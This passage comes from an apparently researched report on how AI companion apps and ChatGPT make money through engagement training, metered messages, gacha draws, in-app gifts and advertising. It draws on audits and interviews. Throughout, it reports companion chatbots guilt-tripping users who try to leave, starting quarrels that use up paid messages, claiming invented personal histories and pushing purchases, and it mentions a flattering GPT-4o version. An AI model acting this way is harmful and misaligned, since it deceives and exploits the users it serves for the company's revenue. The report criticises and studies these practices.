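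Training on engagement could produce clinging farewells too, because engineers who reward replies that keep the user chatting also reward replies that interrupt a goodbye. Chai published such a method in 2023, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated at all. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but not strong evidence. Chai may have changed its training by 2025, and the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface that may not have selected replies the same way the app did. The choice of signal also matters, since Meta's training on hearts made its assistant say goodbye too early.

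A third possibility is that the models are imitating people. People say "so soon?" when guests get up to leave, and the most frequent tactic in the audit was of this kind. The arm-grabbing reply, with its stage direction between asterisks, reads like online role-play fiction, which is presumably common in the models' training data. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also chose from the popular characters on display, and a jealous character would be staying in role if he refused to let the user go. That is a fair defense of the company when the departure is part of the plot, but not when the user has said she is going offline, because a character can be sorry to see her go and still let her leave.

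Imitation cannot be the full explanation, however, because assistants learn from much the same human writing. *DarkBench* (2025), a test of dark patterns in language models, left out confirmshaming, in which a website words the option to refuse so that the user feels ashamed of choosing it. This was partly because "chatbots rarely use emotional manipulation" of that sort. *DarkBench* did not measure how rare it is, but the remark suggests that the companion's persona, prompt or further training matters. Flourish's clean record also suggests this, and the study that tested the app takes it as support for the view that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. The result does prove that a chatbot can say goodbye decently, but with only one such app, nobody can tell whether its purpose, its prompt or its underlying model is responsible.

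Several tests could separate these explanations. If engineers ran the same goodbyes through a model before and after its engagement training and the rate of manipulation jumped, training would be the likely cause. If the rate was high even in a model without such training, and fell when they swapped a possessive character for an easygoing one, imitation would be the better explanation. Evidence of deliberate design would most likely be in the system prompt and in any records of managers comparing farewell messages and keeping the one that held users longest. Most of this material belongs to the companies, but an outsider could still check whether Leo presses Ana harder to stay when her subscription is about to run out, a pattern that imitation of fiction alone would not explain.

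Outsiders can and should repeat the audit, because the apps' models change and the 2025 rates may already be out of date. The newer studies address different questions. Of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, only Replika was in the farewell audit. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language model to check conversations for "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers, guilt over the user's absence and invitations to come back that serve no concrete task. Automatic checking would make it inexpensive to audit every large companion app each month. But *EUDAIMONIA*'s list is stricter than the six tactics, since even "Come back anytime" counts, so the rates would not be comparable with the 37%. A fair comparison over time would require sending the original goodbyes to the same six apps and sorting the replies by the original rules.

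## What changes when messages, gifts and intimacy are sold by the unit?

A subscriber decides once a month or once a year whether to pay. Under metered pricing, Ana may have to decide several times in one evening whether to pay for things she does with Leo, such as another message, a phone call, a picture or a scene in their story. Often she has to decide in the middle of a conversation she cares about.

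### How a conversation turns into a purchase

The simplest method is a message limit. Users can send a certain number of free messages, often per day, and then have to pay or wait. Kindroid, a companion app, is stricter: it ended its free plan in October 2026 and now gives new users about 50 messages in total, according to AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Kindroid Review* (2026). The site's editor paid $13.99 for a month and found that some features still cost extra credits. An eight-second "video selfie" of the character used 5 of the account's 24 credits.

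Candy AI charges for its characters' activities in "tokens", its in-app currency. The review site RoboRhythms lists the prices in tokens, and the dollar figures below assume the smallest pack, 100 tokens for $9.99.

| Purchase | Tokens | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of a voice call | 3 | $0.30 |
| An image | 4 | $0.40 |
| Turning an image into a video | 12 | $1.20 |
| Unlocking private sexual content | 100–400 | $10–$40 |

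At these prices, an hour-long call costs about $18, more than twice the $7.99 a month that Candy AI charges on its quarterly plan. Review sites of this kind often earn referral fees from apps, so their price lists are less reliable than the companies' own.

In-app currencies also make it harder to see what anything costs. The App Store's *Linky AI* page, with prices in Australian dollars, offers 180 coins at both $1.99 and $2.99, 360 coins at $2.99, and 490 coins at $7.99. The largest pack contains 14,200 coins and costs $149.99. Across these packs, a coin costs from 0.8 to 1.7 cents. The cheapest packs may be introductory offers, but a user still has to remember which pack she bought to work out what a picture priced in coins costs in dollars.

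Many apps also give currency away. Replika users earn coins for each new level they reach with their companion, and subscribers also get gems, according to Replika's help pages. Users who open the app daily get further rewards, including a surprise gift on the seventh day, and then the count restarts. Users can also buy gems, which cost $0.99 to $19.99 a bundle in March 2026, according to the price tracker App Pricing Lab. They can spend coins and gems on clothes, furniture and Replika's "Personality Traits & Interests", so they can buy changes to the companion's character.

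Free currency lets people learn how the shop works before they spend money. A very cheap first purchase can have a similar effect. App Pricing Lab's *Talkie Lab* page lists gift packs named for levels 10 and 20 at $0.49 and $1.00, and gem bundles for up to $49.99. The company earns almost nothing from a 49-cent pack, so it probably sells the pack mainly to get users to make their first payment.

Some companies sell progress in the relationship. In Enjoy-AI Town, players create an avatar that lives among AI characters in a simulated town. Coins buy food and gifts, which are tied to a character's intimacy score, and a second currency, Hearts, pays for story chapters and core interactions. Subscribers reach new relationship levels faster. Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, describes these features and cites an estimate that the app earned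 $3.0 million in the 30 days to November 28, 2026. That was nearly five times the previous 30 days' total, while downloads rose by 74%. Revenue per download therefore rose from about $1.65 to $4.50, although some of the money must have come from people who had installed the app earlier.

In August 2026, Enjoy-AI Town made free coins harder to earn. Monthly revenue held steady at about $0.54 million in September and rose to $0.73 million in October, so the change evidently did not drive paying users away. The change probably does not explain November's jump, which came three months later.

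#### Random draws

Linky also lets users spend its currency on "gacha" games, in which they draw random cards of varying rarity. eSafety's *Linky*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, describes cards that reveal a character's secrets. The app's own age rating lists "loot boxes", the video game industry's term for paid random rewards.

Random draws can cost more than people expect. Suppose each draw costs 50 coins, a coin costs 1.2 cents, and the card Ana wants turns up in 2% of draws. On average she will need 50 draws (1 ÷ 0.02), which cost $30. But she has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of still not having the card after 50 draws. One user in ten will still not have it after 113 draws, which cost about $68. If the card reveals Leo's secret, Ana's affection for him gives her a reason to keep gambling.

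### What an audit of five apps found

Rauh and colleagues have made the most detailed study of these features. From more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customize a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed the same script in each app, using a phone restored to its factory settings. The researcher created an account and a character, explored the free features, bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features, and went through the steps to cancel. Pairs of colleagues then independently marked what they saw in recordings of these sessions.

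The team sorted dark patterns by whether they affected the information users received, the choices users had, or something else. It counted signs of anthropomorphism separately.

| App | Information | Choices | Other dark patterns | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
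| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

The team found that all five apps used in-app currencies, which can leave users with "loose change" that they can spend only by coming back. All five also told users that a feature cost money only after they had started to use it. When Paradot users learned that the character was creating memories and tapped to see them, they got a pitch to upgrade instead. Linky handed out its free daily coins on the subscription screen, so users saw the paid plans whenever they collected the coins. Some of the apps' default settings cost users money, for example by selecting a paid chat model when free ones were available. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

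Replika placed the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and the avatar responded warmly when the user bought things for it. This strains two of the duties of honesty. Seeing Leo's face on a sales page makes it seem to Ana that a friend approves of the purchase, and his pleasure at a new jacket suggests that he has some use for it. Ana may accept the jacket as part of their story, just as a child accepts that a doll likes her dress, but the subscription is a real contract with the company.

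The audit also found that HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video ad every time users opened a chat and suggested similar characters when they closed one. Showing an ad at each opening gives the company a reason to encourage many short visits rather than the long conversations that ads every few messages would reward. Paradot carried an ad for a scheme that paid people to post convincing praise of Paradot on social media. The ad appeared to come from a third party, and Rauh and colleagues could not tell how far Paradot was involved.

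The counts don't show that metering makes an app more manipulative than a subscription does. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, yet it had 50 dark patterns across the three categories, almost as many as Paradot (51) and HiWaifu (53). Many of the dark patterns were used to sell subscriptions, including 15 on subscription pages and 20 in in-app ads for them. Of the 100 patterns that affected choices, 53 presented options unequally, such as a large "subscribe" button with a tiny "X" for refusing. All five apps combine subscriptions with an in-app currency, so the audit has no purely metered or purely flat-fee app to compare.

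Researchers also have more to mark in an app with more screens, and a tiny "X" counts the same as a slot machine. The human-likeness column needs similar care. It includes 61 cases in which an app suggested that a character had inner states such as feelings or hunger, but some users enjoy this, and in the app-store reviews the team examined, reviewers praised it more often than they complained about it.

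The sessions were too short to reach the higher relationship levels, where an app might unlock more things to buy. Apps also change quickly, so findings from November 2025 may no longer describe them. The paired researchers disagreed on 4 of the 87 information patterns and 8 of the 100 choice patterns, but on 11 of the 89 in the open category. For example, they disagreed over whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase counts as a dark pattern, and whether an app should have to warn users about random draws. These disputes are about where ordinary selling ends and manipulation begins, and a larger team would probably have had them too.

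### The quarrel that used up the free messages

The audit covered new accounts, while Chen and Hiniker, at the University of Washington, interviewed people who had used these products for months. The 16 interviews lasted about an hour each, and most participants then spent up to a week choosing chat excerpts in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation.

One participant, a 23-year-old woman, had been in a relationship with a character on an app called BIMOBIMO for between three and six months. When they argued, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, after which she had to pay for more, and she said that "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast". He had also told her that he would find her at once if he ever came into the real world, and she concluded that "he probably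 really did love me."

This participant used up her messages trying to repair the relationship, and she seems to have believed there was a relationship to repair. She differs in both respects from a reader who buys the next chapter because a novelist ended the last one on a quarrel. Her situation fits Chen and Hiniker's concept of relationship-based deceptive patterns, because her impulse to mend the relationship served the company at her expense. They note that some of these patterns predate generative AI, such as on-screen characters that press users to do something. A chatbot can apply such pressure in a conversation about the user's own life.

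Other participants described behavior that would also use up messages on a metered app. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, no matter how often she swore she did. In a classroom scene, he ignored the lesson she was trying to follow and became obsessed with the male student beside her. Several companions ended each turn with another question. Some of these companions ran on assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, so clinging behavior also occurs outside apps that charge by the message.

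A study of 16 people can show that something happens and how it feels to the person involved. The paper gives one detailed case of a quarrel that led to a paywall, a mechanism that an audit of new accounts would probably miss because people don't quarrel with a companion they have just met. But the study cannot show how common this is. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of users, one case would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 30%. They were not a random sample, and they chose which excerpts to share.

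The study also cannot show that anyone designed the quarrels to sell messages. As with clinging farewells, the model may have been imitating romantic fiction. BIMOBIMO could check this by comparing free users with people who have unlimited messages. If quarrels broke out equally often in both groups and at any time of day, the character's personality would be the more likely cause. If they clustered just before free users reached their limit, that would be strong evidence of design or of training on sales.

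### Why metering rewards strong feelings

A message limit ties the company's income to how badly Ana wants the next message when her free ones run out. She can easily stop until tomorrow after an ordinary chat about dinner, but she may not be able to sleep if the chat stops at "I don't know if I can trust you anymore".

Suppose the company gives her 50 free messages a day and sells another 100 for $1. Each reply costs $0.002 to produce, as in the earlier examples. She sends 40 messages on a calm evening and 120 on the evening of a quarrel.

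| | Calm evening | Quarrel | Effect of the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message limit with paid extra messages | −$0.08 | +$0.76 | +$0.84 |
| Flat subscription already paid | −$0.08 | −$0.24 | −$0.16 |

Under the flat subscription, the quarrel costs the company 16 cents and might make Ana cancel. Under the message limit, it turns a small loss into a profit. The company loses $2.40 on her over a month of 30 calm evenings, but makes $0.96 if four of those evenings include a quarrel. A quarrel could also drive her away for good, so the company would profit most from quarrels that always end in reconciliation.

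Gifts make income depend less on how long users talk and more on what they feel. A virtual scarf costs almost nothing to produce. If it sells for $5, it brings in as much margin as 625 messages sold at a cent each, before the app store takes its share. The company can therefore make money without keeping Ana talking for hours, if it offers her an item when she feels sorry, grateful or in love. Suppose Leo writes, "I've been so cold since we fought. There's a blue scarf in the shop." He has told her something false about himself, hidden who gets the money and played on her guilt.

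Unit sales also give engineers a better training signal than renewals do, because a purchase made 20 seconds after a reply is much easier to trace to that reply than a renewal is. Engineers could train a reward model to predict purchases, as Chai's engineers trained one to predict continued conversation. Leo could then learn which kinds of reply sell, without anyone telling him to start a quarrel. None of the company papers described earlier reports training on purchases, so this remains a prediction.

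### Who pays?

Most users of apps with unit sales probably pay nothing. Indicator reports that people have downloaded Linky from Google's store more than 10 million times. If only a tenth of those people still used the app, its $700,000 of in-app purchases in one month would average 70 cents each. That is less than the price of the smallest coin pack, so most of them cannot have bought anything that month.

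No companion app seems to have published figures on how its revenue divides among paying users. The best comparison comes from mobile games, which have used the same methods for longer. In *Age of Ishtaria*, a free role-playing game that sells extras, about 2% of players may have provided up to half of the revenue between 2014 and 2017, according to *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models* (2018). At that ratio, the average top spender brings in 49 times as much as the average for all other players.

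Two other datasets show a similar pattern. *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (2017) examined 15 months of purchases inside iPhone apps and found that most users spent $20 or less, while 2.4% spent more than $1,000. *Collaborative-Enhanced Prediction of Spending on Newly Downloaded Mobile Games under Consumption Uncertainty* (2024) analyzed data from August 2022 and found that most people spent nothing on a game they had recently downloaded. Among those who did spend, the amounts varied widely, with a standard deviation more than nine times the average.

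If companion apps follow the same pattern, a few users have great influence over the product. Suppose Leo's app has 1,000 users, of whom 980 spend $1 a month and 20 spend $49. Each group brings in $980. A new version of Leo that persuades the 20 to spend 50% more would raise total revenue by 25%, even if the others noticed no difference. That version would win a test based on average revenue per user, and a survey of typical users might find nothing wrong. In the experiments with simulated users described earlier, a model learned to treat a susceptible 2% differently from everyone else. Training a companion model on purchases would create an incentive for the same behavior.

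The most important unknown is who the heavy payers are. They may be well-off people who enjoy collecting pictures, or lonely people in distress. The iPhone study gives a small clue. More than two thirds of its big spenders were in the top 1% in half of the months or fewer, so their spending came in bursts. If bursts of spending on a companion tended to follow a bereavement or a quarrel with the character, that would be a warning sign. Companies have the records to check this. One developer, Campo of the chatbot site Seewa AI, showed The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) how he reads users' conversations on his laptop. He said he would not call users addicted, but that some share their daily lives and "get attached."

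### The case for selling by the unit

Unit pricing suits people who use a companion only occasionally. Someone who wants one ten-minute call a month would pay Candy AI about $3 for tokens if she could buy them without a subscription, and a free user who never reaches the limit pays nothing. Flat subscriptions can be unfair to light users, since people often keep paying for an app they have stopped using. A high bill does not prove exploitation. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old autistic man, said his companions helped his mental health and that "the $40 is worth it."

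His case also shows how hard it can be to separate the benefit from the dishonesty. He felt understood partly because his companion claimed to be autistic too, with a family who had resented its autism. He got the comfort he paid for if he took this as fiction, but if he believed it, he was paying for sympathy based on a past the model had made up.

Message limits can also protect people. In reviews on another version of the App Store's *Linky AI* page, some users describe needing a limit, and one mentions staying up all night "glued to my phone". A limit gives such a person a natural place to stop, but it protects them only if it ends the session. When the company sells more messages at that point, the limit restrains people who are short of money or not very involved, and does least for those who most want to continue. A company that meant its limit as protection could let Ana set her own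 in the morning and refuse to sell her more messages that night.

Replika's App Store description offers a different defense, saying that the right AI "doesn't keep you in" and that Replika nudges people to see friends and take walks. Replika may well do this in conversation, but it also rewards people for opening the app seven days in a row. That gives them a reason to keep returning, though collecting the reward takes only a moment and leaves time to go out.

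Games also sell costumes, random draws and extra turns, and most adults enjoy them without harm. Much of what companion apps sell is no worse, and a user who likes dressing an avatar needs no protection from it. The comparison is weaker when the character takes part in the sale. A player who buys a sword knows that the game company is selling it, and she can refuse without worrying about hurting anyone. When Leo admires a scarf in the shop, Ana is dealing with the seller through someone she has come to trust, and declining the scarf can feel like rejecting him.

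## Can an assistant carry advertisements and keep its answers independent?

Advertising lets a company earn money from people who never buy anything from it. ChatGPT now shows labelled advertisements with its answers, and OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence on the answers, a promise it calls answer independence. If OpenAI keeps it, a café owner can ask ChatGPT whether she needs a $4,000 espresso machine without wondering whether an advertiser influenced the answer.

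### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and saw them as a "last resort" (Deda, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, 2026). On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads. It published five principles, which PPC Land (2026) summarizes. OpenAI said that advertising should help pay for wider access to AI, that ads do not influence answers, and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. It also said that users can switch off personalization and always have some way to avoid ads, and that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

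OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans stayed free of ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In March OpenAI announced pilots of ChatGPT ads in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August 11 it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In May it opened a self-service tool for buying ads and let advertisers pay per click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). It also began showing ads to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, The Keyword reports. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the program at more than 40 countries at the end of August, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside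 Its Answer Generation System* (2026) put it at 89 by late October.

OpenAI reports advertising revenue as an annualized run rate, which scales up a recent period to twelve months. The rate was $1 billion on August 31. In early December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said it had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $3 billion figure includes one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so $2 billion is a safer guide to normal business. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's total revenue, which the company expects to be about $35 billion in 2026.

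Advertising revenue is also small per user. OpenAI reported in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. At the $2 billion rate, that is about 14 cents per weekly user per month. PPC Land puts traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. If messages have grown in line with users, advertising revenue per message (r in the margin formula) is about $0.0013. This average includes messages from subscribers who see no ads, so r is somewhat higher for everyone else.

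Estimates of how often ads appear vary widely, mainly because researchers ask different kinds of questions. WIRED saw ads after about 20% of 500 questions in March, according to LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026). Marketing firms have since reported ads in one in eight responses (Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*), one in four (Deda, whose 50,006 prompts were all commercial) and 51% in the United States (cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study*). The lowest figure comes from a public library of ChatGPT ads used in *CHO-Bench* (2026), which recorded 3,602 ads across 127,801 US conversations, or about 3 per 100. Someone who mostly tells ChatGPT about her day probably sees ads at closer to this rate, but none of these studies measured that.

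### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT which espresso machine would suit a small café. EconoTimes describes the steps that follow:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Further checks remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant, over budget or against policy.
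4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as "relevance-weighted, second-price". In a common version, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a maker of espresso machines bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a furniture chain bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. The furniture chain wins, 2.0 to 1.8, and pays $3.60 a click, just enough to match its rival's score. When the test began, OpenAI said that it would show the most relevant ad first. It still describes relevance as the main factor, but in an auction like this one a less relevant advertiser can win by bidding more.

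The system always uses the current conversation to choose ads. Depending on the user's country and settings, it may also use past chats, stored memories and the ads they have clicked or hidden. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats or personal details. Many advertisers also install tools that send OpenAI a report when an ad leads to a sale. According to cloro, links in the ads carry a tag that identifies ChatGPT as the source, so a shop that advertises only in chats about one subject can guess what a visitor who clicked its ad was discussing.

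Advertising is only one way for chat data to reach other companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) monitored the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. Three of them shared readable parts of conversations through a tool that records what visitors do on a website.

OpenAI does not show ads to anyone it believes to be under 18, or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". This should protect Ana if she writes that she is depressed. It is less clear what happens if she writes that she has nobody to eat dinner with, which could count as a mental health topic or as a good moment to advertise meal kits. A meal kit ad would be labeled and might be accurate, but she would see it because she had confided something painful. Software also misjudges topics, and Deda found that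 one ad in seven appeared for the wrong one.

### What other companies have decided

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence* that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize advertising across its apps. A user might see no ads in the chat and then find one on Instagram that reflects what she told the chatbot. Meta profits from what she reveals, which gives it a reason to build chatbots that ask personal questions. The incentive alone doesn't show that Meta does this, and its published work on its AI characters describes training them for engagement, not to draw out personal information.

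Google sells ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and chooses them partly from the text of the summary. In December 2025 it said that its assistant, Gemini, would stay free of ads. Microsoft shows ads in its assistant, Copilot, and makes much the same promise as OpenAI to keep ads separate from answers. By contrast, Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and later stopped selling ads.

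Anthropic has made the broadest promise. It says that Claude will show no sponsored links beside conversations, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include product placements users did not ask for. Users can see whether sponsored links appear, but they have to trust the company on the other two. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that consumers have little reason to expect the promise to last, since other companies have attracted users with an ad-free service and later introduced ads. OpenAI turned to advertising less than two years after Altman called it a "last resort." Even if Anthropic keeps its promise, Claude remains subject to the pressures of a subscription business.

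### What separation blocks and what it leaves open

OpenAI says it runs its advertising on services, models and code separate from those that write the answers. The advertising system receives the conversation but sends nothing back to the model that is answering Ana. Without information about which ad will appear below its reply, the model cannot praise one manufacturer's machine in return for payment. If this description is accurate, the separation prevents the most obvious kind of corruption, but outsiders cannot inspect the system to check.

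Even if OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from the model's answers, advertising could still influence how OpenAI trains the model and chooses which version to release, in several indirect ways.

More messages give OpenAI more places to put ads. The pledge not to optimize for time spent addresses this but does not cover return visits, which OpenAI tracks. However, OpenAI does not seem to be short of ad space. The Information reported in November that the company had turned to two outside firms to find advertisers for unsold space (*OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). In most campaigns, advertisers also now pay by the click or for a result such as a sale, so another hour of conversation without a click earns OpenAI nothing from them. At present, advertising probably gives OpenAI only a weak reason to keep Ana talking.

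OpenAI has a stronger reason to care what a user talks about. A conversation about depression should carry no ads, while travel questions produced the most in WIRED's test. That difference is documented, but its effect on the model is only inferred. For example, a team might train ChatGPT to end more replies with an offer to compare a few products because users seem to like it, and so raise advertising income without meaning to or consulting any advertiser.

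A good answer can also reduce ad revenue. In November 2025 Altman said that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly", since a person who gets a perfect answer has no need to click on anything else. The same logic applies to ChatGPT. Suppose Ana asks about her old espresso machine, which is leaking. "Replace the rubber seal, which costs about $5" solves the problem, while "Machines of that age often need replacing" makes her more likely to click on an ad for a new one. Both replies could be true, and the second would not favor any particular brand. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's models have shifted toward answers like the second.

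The most worrying way advertising could affect answers is by influencing which candidate model OpenAI releases. OpenAI compares versions on real users, a test that the flattering version of GPT-4o passed. If one version happened to produce 5% more clicks on ads, it would bring in an extra $100 million a year at the $2 billion rate. A manager who saw that figure would find it hard to disregard, whatever OpenAI has promised. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that the company wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of adding users. No public evidence shows that advertising revenue has ever influenced the decision to release a model. A simple precaution would be to keep advertising figures away from the people who make that decision.

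In September, OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, described in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that the business sponsors. The promise of answer independence covers ChatGPT's own replies, while the agent speaks for its sponsor. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT for months may extend some of that trust to the agent.

Users may doubt the answers even if OpenAI keeps its promise. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing advertising for a product that people had asked about made the AI seem less neutral and reduced their trust in it. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but did not say what those measures were.

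### How a platform might set ads, free use and prices together

A company that sells both subscriptions and advertising has to decide how good the free service should be, how many ads it should carry and what to charge people who want to avoid them. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a single platform with no competitors offers a range of plans. Each plan has a quality q, an ad load α between 0 (no ads) and 1 (the maximum), and a price T. Quality covers how capable the model is, how much computing it spends on an answer and how many messages the plan allows. Users differ in how much they value quality. This value, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a user's net benefit is

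θq(1 − δα) − T

Here δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys, for instance because users trust the answers less or hold back details that would have made them better. The platform's profit on the same user is

T + λqα + r̄(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The two middle terms are advertising revenue, where λ measures how much that revenue rises with service quality and r̄ measures the part that does not depend on quality. The last term is the cost of providing quality.

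If the platform sells only subscriptions, a good cheap plan draws away users who would have paid for the expensive one, so the platform does best to offer nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. With advertising, these users also bring in money, and they bring in more if the service is good, so the platform gives some of them a useful plan with the maximum ad load. Ads shown to users in the middle of the range are still profitable but spoil a service those users value more, so the platform shows them fewer ads. It also spends less on the quality of their service than it would without advertising. Users at the top get the same ad-free service as before, but the platform can charge them more because the middle plan they could switch to is worse.

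The following table applies the formulas to three users, using values from one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.15). Useful quality is the quality that remains after the damage from ads, and prices are in the model's own units.

| User's valuation of quality (θ) | Subscriptions only | Subscriptions and ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No useful service | Useful quality 0.05, full ad load, price 0.02 |
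| 0.75 | Useful quality 0.50, no ads, price 0.31 | Useful quality 0.24, 71% ad load, price 0.14 |
| 1 | Useful quality 1, no ads, price 0.75 | Useful quality 1, no ads, price 0.79 |

The first user gains a little. The second pays less than half as much but is worse off, because the service has lost half its useful quality. The third pays 5% more for the same service. With these values, advertising benefits about 42% of users and harms 33%, while the remaining quarter still get nothing useful.

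In the model, a limit on advertising can also be better for users than either a ban or no limit. In one numerical example, users' total benefit is highest when the ad load is capped at about 78% of the maximum, where it is 18% higher than under a ban and 55% higher than with no cap. This result depends on the values chosen. When some users get no useful service even with ads, introducing a slight limit makes users worse off in total, because it removes revenue that was paying for someone's access. When computing gets cheaper, the platform improves its service and shows fewer ads to users in the middle, though its total advertising revenue can still rise.

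OpenAI's plans are structured similarly, with ads on Free and Go, none on Plus, and fewer messages for Free users who turn ads off. Ji and colleagues caution that this does not confirm their predictions. OpenAI also has strong competitors, which should limit how far it can weaken one plan to protect another. The model's main limitation on the question of honesty is that it assumes the damage from ads is fixed and defines quality as capability and access. It can therefore be used to predict that advertising will pay for a more capable free assistant, but not whether that assistant will be more or less honest.

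### How could an outsider test the promise?

Because users can turn off ads, an experiment could test whether ads affect the answers. A tester could open several hundred Free accounts, switch ads off in a random half and put the same questions to all of them. Raters who did not know which account each answer came from would count the answers that named or praised a brand that advertises on ChatGPT. If such brands normally appear in 10% of answers, the tester would need about 3,800 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%.

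An advertiser could run a different test by switching its ads on and off in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether ChatGPT recommends its brand more often in the weeks when the ads run. The weeks need to be random because popular brands probably both advertise more and come up more often in answers, so a simple correlation between the two would be misleading.

Both experiments look for direct influence and would miss indirect influence, because accounts with and without ads presumably use the same model, which OpenAI trained and selected under commercial pressure. To look for indirect influence, a tester could give each new model the same list of everyday problems, such as a leaking coffee machine, a stiff back or an empty weekend, and count how often it suggests buying something when a free remedy exists. An increase would not prove that advertising was responsible, because models change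 for many reasons, but it would give journalists and regulators a specific question to ask OpenAI.

Published studies have concentrated on the ads themselves. In August 2026, Emma Lurie and three other researchers reported an audit that used 91 simulated accounts. It found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Cloro deliberately leaves ordinary product recommendations out of its count, so its figures can't show whether advertisers get more of them. Other studies, such as *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), have tested whether language models favor sponsored products when a company's instructions encourage them to. These tests can show what a model would do if OpenAI gave it such instructions, but not whether OpenAI does.

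No one seems to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without ads yet. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the first experiment needs fewer than 8,000 answers and Deda's study of the ads used more than 50,000 prompts.

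## What happens when the sponsored product is inside the answer?

In an invented example, Ana tells Leo, her AI companion, that she has slept badly all week. "Try the Moonrest pillow," he says. "I think it was made for you." If the pillow's maker pays Leo's company for that line, it is product placement. Ana can ignore a labelled advertisement below the chat and still use the answer, but she can't separate the two when the answer itself is the advertisement.

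### Which forms exist?

| Form | What the company earns money for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales commission | A purchase that follows the chatbot's recommendation | In use, mainly in shopping and travel |
| Sponsored recommendation | Naming a brand or ranking it higher | In use in some tools for AI agents |
| Branded character | A character or agent that speaks for a business | OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents in ChatGPT |
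| Auction for space in the text | A position inside a generated reply | Research designs and prototypes |

Microsoft was already putting ads into Bing Chat by March 2023, according to press coverage cited in *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024). Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com have travel chatbots, and Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus. Wu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) that these chatbots have to balance satisfying the user against the company's profits.

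A less visible form of advertising reaches users through AI agents, which call outside tools to search or shop. Many of these tools use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). This is a lower bound, since they could not look behind logins. On about half of the servers that returned ads, the operator had inserted the ads itself, often as links that earn it a commission.

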